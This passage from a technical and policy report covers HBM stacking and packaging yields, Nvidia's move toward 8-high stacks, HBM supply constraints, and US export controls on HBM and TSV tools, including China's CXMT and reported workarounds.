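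Yields were also higher when the essential pads were close together than when they were scattered over the die, which favours HBM designs with their vias in a central stripe. Spares protected against voids only if each pad had its own, about 0.2 millimetres away for single dies and at least 0.4 millimetres away for whole wafers. When 20 pads shared one spare, the particle yield did not improve, probably because a single void tends to destroy several neighbouring pads at once. Shared spares, which work well against isolated via faults, are therefore of little use against voids.

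HBM has a much coarser pitch than the bonds Chen and Gupta modelled, so their alignment results matter less for it. Their particle results are more relevant, because the voids particles cause are wide enough to cover many pads at either pitch. If each die in a 16-layer stack measured 12.8 by 11 millimetres, like SK hynix's HBM4 part, only about 10% of stacks would have no particle in any joint at 0.1 particles per square centimetre. At 0.01, about 80% would. Some particles would land where they do no harm, but a maker of 16-layer stacks needs a much cleaner process than a company that bonds only one layer.

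Laboratory results for single bonds vary widely. Ahmad and colleagues report that Applied Materials and the toolmaker EV Group achieved a 98% yield on chains of 20 million links at a pitch of 0.45 micrometres. If 98% of the chains had no break, only about one link in a billion failed. Intel, which was trying to bond at lower temperatures, measured an electrical yield of around 60% in two of three samples, but considers this a lower bound because its test had limitations. Both groups bonded whole wafers, so neither result covers placing single dies, as HBM requires.

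### From stack to package

A good stack still has to survive packaging. Hu, Liang and colleagues, in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, describe the process at TSMC. The name "Chip on Wafer on Substrate" follows the order of assembly:

1. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, complete with wiring, TSVs and capacitors that steady the voltage.
2. It bonds known-good processor dies and HBM stacks side by side onto this wafer, using microbumps 30 to 60 micrometres apart.
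3. It fills the gaps with resin and encases the dies.
4. It cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own processor and memory.
5. It solders each module to a package substrate and adds a lid or a stiffening ring.

From the second step on, a fault can waste everything already on the interposer. A package with two processor dies and eight 12-layer stacks contains 96 DRAM dies and eight base dies, all of which have passed their tests, and a single bad joint can make the whole package unusable. Manufacturers lose 16 good stacks per 100 packages at a packaging yield of 98%, and 80 at a yield of 90%. According to ServeTheHome, manufacturers used to install memory last, but HBM now goes in early and has to withstand the heat and mechanical stress of the later steps.

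The more parts a package contains, the more reliable each part must be. TSMC (2026) plans to produce a package with about 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks in 2028. For 98% of these packages to work, each of the 30 parts can cause a failure in only about one in 1,500 packages. With two compute dies and eight stacks, each part could cause a failure in one in 500 packages for the same yield.

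Large interposers are also hard to make. A lithography machine can expose only about 830 square millimetres at a time, an area known as a reticle. For a silicon interposer three times that size, TSMC has to stitch together four mask patterns, which slows production and can cause errors at the seams. A wafer has room for at most 28 of these interposers. Larger interposers are also more likely to contain a defect. With 0.01 fatal defects per square centimetre, 78% of interposers of 2,500 square millimetres would work, compared with 99% of silicon pieces of 100 square millimetres.

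TSMC offers three versions of CoWoS. Intel's rival technology is EMIB-T, a form of its Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge.

| Package | Where the fine wiring lies | TSVs outside the memory stacks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | Across one large silicon interposer | Throughout the interposer | Defects and stitching in large interposers |
| CoWoS-R | In an interposer of polymer and copper | None in the interposer | Coarser wiring |
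| CoWoS-L | In small silicon bridges inside a moulded interposer | In the bridges | Round wafers limit size and waste space |
| EMIB-T | In small silicon bridges inside the package substrate | In the bridges | Substrate yield and warping |

According to TSMC's product page *CoWoS*, CoWoS-S can reach about 3.3 reticles, and the company recommends CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L for anything larger. The polymer in CoWoS-R flexes, which reduces strain on the joints, but its wires need a pitch of at least 4 micrometres. CoWoS-L uses silicon only in small bridges, placed where dies need dense connections. Hu and colleagues made bridges with lines as narrow as 0.8 micrometres and put more than ten of them in one test package. Because TSMC uses only known-good bridges, a defect wastes a small piece of silicon instead of a whole interposer. Copper columns carry power and signals through the moulded material between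 the bridges.

EMIB-T uses bridges instead of an interposer. Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) explains that the company sets the bridges into cavities in the substrate. In the original EMIB, the bridges have no TSVs, so power for the circuits above them has to come in from the side. The TSVs in EMIB-T carry power straight up, which Intel claims reduces the voltage drop by 68–80%. Substrates also come from rectangular panels, which suit large packages better than round wafers do. But large packages bend, and Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in Intel's 240 by 240 millimetre test sample.

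TSMC appears to be ahead on yield. In May 2026, a TSMC vice president said that its 5.5-reticle CoWoS yield exceeded 98% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, 2026). By August it had reached 99% in some cases, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMC unveils advanced packaging breakthroughs and 2nm roadmap at symposium* cites a report of about 90% for EMIB-T. In September, DIGITIMES (2026) reported that Google was considering CoWoS as a backup for its 2027 TPU AI accelerator because EMIB-T substrate yields were lagging.

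Intel, however, says that EMIB's assembly yields are comparable to those of ordinary packages of equal complexity. Both accounts could be true, since one is about substrates and the other about assembly. If Intel finds a faulty substrate before attaching the dies, it loses little more than the substrate, whereas a failed assembly wastes a processor and its memory. If the 90% refers to substrates, EMIB-T wastes far fewer good dies than a comparison with TSMC's 98% would suggest, although a shortage of good substrates could still delay production.

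### Nvidia's shift towards shorter stacks

Another way to reduce these losses is to build shorter stacks. In August 2026, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix to make 8-high stacks a larger share of the HBM4 for its Vera Rubin platform. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) attributes the request to heat, packaging yield and memory availability.

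An 8-high stack can have the same bandwidth as a 12-high one, because both have 2,048 data connections, but it has a third less capacity. Vera Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 per processor, the capacity of eight 12-high stacks with 3 gigabytes per die. Eight 8-high stacks of the same dies would provide 192 gigabytes, so large models would have to be spread over more processors, or each processor would serve fewer users.

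In return, shorter stacks let the same supply of DRAM equip more processors. At 97% success per layer, 1,000 tested dies make about 58 working 12-high stacks or 98 working 8-high ones. With eight stacks per processor, that is enough for 7 processors using 12-high stacks or 12 using 8-high ones. At 99% per layer, the same dies make about 74 or 115 stacks. Most of the gain comes from using fewer dies per processor, and the rest comes from better yield. The benefit for cooling may be modest. With the microbump resistance used earlier and 20 watts rising from the base die, removing four joints would lower the base die's temperature by only about 2.4 °C.

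Nvidia is weighing a similar change for Rubin Ultra, the successor due in the second half of 2027, which was originally planned with 12-high HBM4E. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia began evaluating 8-high HBM4E, 8-high HBM4 and 12-high HBM4 in the third quarter of 2026, because DRAM was in short supply and the validation and yield of 12-high HBM4E were uncertain. Speed depends more on the generation than on the height. HBM4E would allow 14 to 16 Gb/s per connection, compared with 11 to 12 Gb/s for an improved HBM4.

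Kwon (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, cites a report by The Information that some Rubin Ultra samples had 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory, far below the one-terabyte maximum that Nvidia had announced. Cutting each stack from 12 layers to 8 removes only a third of the capacity, so the samples must differ from the announced design in other ways too, perhaps in the number of stacks.

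The doubts about yield in these reports concern the 12-high version of HBM4E, not 12-high stacks in general, since SK hynix already mass-produces them in HBM4. The DRAM shortage would also favour shorter stacks, even if every layer succeeded. By September, Nvidia was reportedly leaning towards 8-high memory for Rubin Ultra, and Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, gives cost as a reason. Samsung and SK hynix aim to start volume shipments of 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*.

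## HBM as a supply bottleneck and a target of export controls

Nvidia is accepting less memory per processor partly because HBM is scarce. That scarcity has also made HBM a target of US export controls meant to slow China's production of AI chips. Policy analysts call an input a chokepoint when buyers need it, only a few companies make it, and replacing it or getting it another way takes a long time.

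### Three suppliers

HBM has very few makers. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research's estimates that SK hynix earned 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). CXMT, China's largest memory maker, earned 10% of worldwide DRAM revenue but had not yet started regular production of HBM3E.

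Accelerators can run AI without HBM, but they need it to be compact and efficient. Matching the bandwidth of eight HBM4 stacks would take about nine GeForce RTX 5090 cards, which use board-mounted memory. The operator would have to power nine processors and split the model between them over much slower links.

New supply arrives slowly because a DRAM factory usually takes years to build and equip. TrendForce expects DRAM supply to remain tight in 2027.

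HBM also competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers. Micron has said that HBM3E needs about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same number of bits. HBM must then sell for at least three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer, before the cost of stacking. If ordinary DRAM rises from $4 to $10 a gigabyte, for example, that minimum rises from $12 to $30. Suppliers usually agree on HBM prices with customers well in advance, so a sudden rise in ordinary DRAM prices gives suppliers a reason to move wafers away from HBM.

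### Memory, packaging or processors

An accelerator also needs a processor die and a 2.5D package. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was short of both CoWoS capacity and wafers for its two most advanced processes. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). The company is considering a 20% increase in CoWoS prices, according to *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware).

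AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which draws on Taiwanese reporting, puts CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) gives an intermediate figure based on market rumours. These numbers are rough, but they can be used to estimate memory demand. About ten 5.5-reticle packages fit on a wafer, so 130,000 wafers could hold 1.3 million packages. If each package had eight 12-high stacks, they would need about 125 million working DRAM dies a month. Actual demand is lower because many CoWoS packages are smaller or contain less memory. Still, doubling packaging capacity will not double accelerator output unless memory supply keeps up.

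None of these reports ranks the three shortages. Nvidia's behaviour suggests that memory is the tightest for its next products, because a company with enough HBM would have less reason to give up a third of each stack's capacity. The memory shortage may also take the longest to fix. Chen reports waits of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, and a new DRAM factory takes much longer. For other chip designers, the limit may be TSMC's processor wafers or packaging. In China, the evidence that memory is the limit is clearer.

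### The December 2024 rule

The US restricted HBM exports in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), a regulation from the Commerce Department's export-control office. It requires a licence to send HBM to China and other countries under US arms embargoes if the memory exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the stack or package

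| Memory | GB/s | Area (mm²) | GB/s per mm² | Treatment under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 chip on an RTX 5090 | 112 | 168 | 0.7 | Below the limit |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Controlled, but may qualify for an exception |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Controlled |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 141 | 14.5 | Controlled |

The limit separates HBM from ordinary memory by a wide margin. The Bureau of Industry and Security based it on bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The definition also applies to memory that does not follow JEDEC's standards.

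The US export rule can cover products from the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung through the "foreign direct product" principle, under which the US claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The US presumes it will deny licence applications for buyers headquartered in China, while foreign-owned companies operating there can generally expect approval.

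A narrow exception covers memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. The seller must have its headquarters in the US or an allied country and ship to a packaging plant without going through a distributor. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory itself. If the plant belongs to a company from outside the US and its allies, the plant must send the finished chips back to the seller, which checks that all the stacks are there. If the seller finds a discrepancy of more than 1%, it must stop shipping until it can explain the difference, and it must report any discrepancy it cannot resolve.

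### Why packaged memory follows other rules

Export controls no longer classify HBM as HBM once a manufacturer packages it with a processor whose main function is computing. The finished accelerator then falls under the limits on processors, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considered sufficient. The bureau was concerned about HBM sold separately, which Chinese companies could put into their own accelerators. A stack attached to a base die that only controls the memory is still classified as HBM.

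The main measure for processors is total processing performance, roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Under the 2024 text, a data-centre chip reached the strictest category at 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre was also high enough. Neither measure includes memory bandwidth.

Nvidia's H20 fell below the 2024 limits even though its HBM supplies about 4,000 GB/s, more than the H100's. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 2,368, and its large die keeps its performance density low. Chinese companies could therefore buy the H20 without a licence, but buying its HBM stacks separately required one. In April 2025 the US began requiring licences for the H20 as well, and that summer it agreed to grant them.

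### Controls on the tools

The 2024 rule also covers equipment for making TSVs. An etching machine needs a licence for China if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It etches silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute.
- The depth of its holes varies by no more than 2% across a wafer.
- It makes TSVs with an aspect ratio of at least 10:1.

A via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep is exactly at the aspect-ratio limit of 10:1. A machine that could only etch vias 8 micrometres wide and 56 deep, a ratio of 7:1, would fall outside this control, as would a machine that etches more slowly than the rate limit. At 6 micrometres a minute, etching 50 micrometres takes a little over 8 minutes, compared with about 7 at the limit. A manufacturer could accept wider vias or slower production, although wider vias take up more of the die. China's AMEC and Naura also make TSV etching equipment, so these limits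 raise the cost of making TSVs but do not prevent it.

A related control covers dry-etching machines that expose the tips of the vias after thinning. These machines detect when the tips appear and compensate for uneven grinding.

The 2024 text restricts bonding tools much less and leaves them off its main list of controlled chipmaking equipment. Some die bonders appear on a lower-level list under anti-terrorism controls, which do not normally require a licence for China. That entry covers machines for "hybrid integrated circuits", an older term for several components mounted on one base, and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. US suppliers may still need a licence if the buyer is on a restricted list or makes advanced chips at the site. The rule largely exempts foreign-made bonders shipped from allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, even to companies on a restricted list.

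The 2024 rule also widened the definition of advanced DRAM to cover HBM, so producing HBM triggers restrictions on US equipment for the whole factory. In January 2025 the Commerce Department lowered the thresholds and added a criterion of more than 3,000 TSVs per die.

### Finished accelerators and the MATCH Act

US policy on finished accelerators has since loosened. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% share of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for accelerators below certain limits, including a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. The H200's six HBM3E stacks provide 4,800 GB/s, so a Chinese company could apply for an accelerator containing memory that it had little chance of importing separately.

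Congress is considering stricter controls on equipment. In *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions. If they did not, the US would impose its own controls on their toolmakers. *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, says the bill covers servicing as well as sales. Servicing matters because complex chipmaking tools need regular maintenance and spare parts.

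The bill would affect many of the suppliers that the 2024 rule largely left to their own governments. Its best-known target is the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the bill was much more likely to be adopted because it had been added to the annual US defence legislation. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition at a meeting of EU ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Congress had not decided on the bill as of 2 December.

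### CXMT's HBM3E

Reuters reported on 28 October that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026. The report, as summarised by Popa, relies on two unnamed people, who put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. One said the speed of CXMT's HBM3E in tests was closer to that of SK hynix's HBM3 than to that of its HBM3E. CXMT supplied both a standard version and an updated one meant to improve yield.

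Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. "Risk production" means an early run before the manufacturer has finished proving the process. The two timetables are compatible if CXMT makes small quantities first.

The Reuters figures are for "chips", which could mean dies or finished stacks. If they measure the yield of the whole process, CXMT must start 32 dies for every working 8-high stack at a yield of 25%, while SK hynix needs about 11 at 70%. If they cover only die production or only stacking, both companies need more dies, but CXMT still needs about 2.8 times as many as SK hynix, assuming their other losses are equal.

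HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) appears to put CXMT's yields at 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps. Their product is 21%, close to the article's overall figure of 20%. The wording is unclear and the source, a small Hungarian site, is weak, but the split fits the argument by Patel and colleagues that HBM makers lose more to bad dies than to bad stacking. If the split is right, controls on the equipment that makes DRAM cells and wiring hurt CXMT more than controls on TSV or bonding tools.

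HardverFokusz.hu also reports that each die has 3,000 TSVs. The US definition of advanced DRAM covers dies with more than 3,000, so CXMT may have designed its die to stay within that limit, although the number could also be a coincidence or rounded. Staying within it would not exempt the product, because a 24-gigabyte stack far exceeds the separate limit on memory density. Having few TSVs could also leave fewer for power connections, which might help explain the low speed.

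CXMT can produce useful quantities of HBM even at low yield. If it used 10,000 wafers a month, with about 550 dies on each, an overall yield of 25% would give it roughly 170,000 8-high stacks a month, enough for 21,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. At a 70% yield, the same wafers would supply about 60,000 accelerators. CXMT would also give up the ordinary DRAM it could have made from those wafers, a considerable loss when DRAM prices are high.

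### Stockpiles and other routes

Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM before the controls took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled up to 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators. A stockpile can only delay the effect of a control, and by October 2026, according to Popa, Chinese chip designers could not get enough advanced memory to increase production.

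Some buyers in China get HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. SemiAnalysis also described a workaround that relied on export controls treating HBM differently when it is packaged with a logic die. Suppliers attached HBM2E stacks to cheap logic dies with weak solder, so that buyers in China could remove the stacks and reuse them. The limits on processors did not block these packages because the logic dies had so little computing power.

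Huawei is also developing its own HBM. In September 2025 it announced two types for its Ascend 950 accelerators, with bandwidths of 1,600 and 4,000 GB/s per processor. The higher bandwidth is about equal to the H20's.

In November 2025 Wei Shaojun of Tsinghua University proposed a more ambitious plan that would avoid separate HBM stacks. It would hybrid-bond 14-nanometre logic to 18-nanometre DRAM, both made with older processes that Chinese factories can run. Wei argued that this could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre processors because short vertical connections would reduce the time and energy needed to move data. The 2024 rule left the necessary bonding tools largely uncontrolled, but it classes 14-nanometre logic as advanced, so US equipment for making the logic remains restricted. The design would also face the particle and alignment problems of hybrid bonding, and some of its extra bandwidth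 might go unused, as in the simulations by Liu and colleagues. The plan could make older logic more competitive, but Wei's comparison with Nvidia needs evidence from a working chip.

### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the export controls can point to higher costs and delays. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory became more expensive. SK hynix began mass production of HBM3 in June 2022 and HBM3E in March 2024. CXMT's product is called HBM3E, but its reported speed is closer to that of HBM3. If CXMT begins mass production at the end of 2026, it will be nearly three years behind SK hynix judging by the name, or more than four judging by the speed.

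The controls do not explain all of this. CXMT was already behind when the controls began, and the worldwide memory shortage would have raised prices in China anyway. The price of unofficial imports is better evidence of the controls' effect, because a large premium over the normal price suggests that they make HBM harder to get. The premium also confirms that some HBM still gets through.

Critics argue that the controls help CXMT by giving it customers. A Chinese chip designer that could freely buy SK hynix's HBM3E would have little reason to pay more for a slower product, and without early buyers CXMT would have fewer chances to improve its yield. But China's government has pursued a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2024. The controls probably did more to make Chinese companies willing to buy local HBM than to change the government's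 plans.

Policymakers and analysts also disagree about what the controls are for. Every 100,000 H200s sold to China would contain 600,000 HBM3E stacks, about as many as the hypothetical CXMT line above would make in three and a half months. Those sales would give Chinese AI developers more computing power without giving Huawei memory for its own processors. They are compatible with the 2024 rule's stated aim of slowing China's production of advanced AI chips, but they undermine the broader aim of limiting the computing power available to China.
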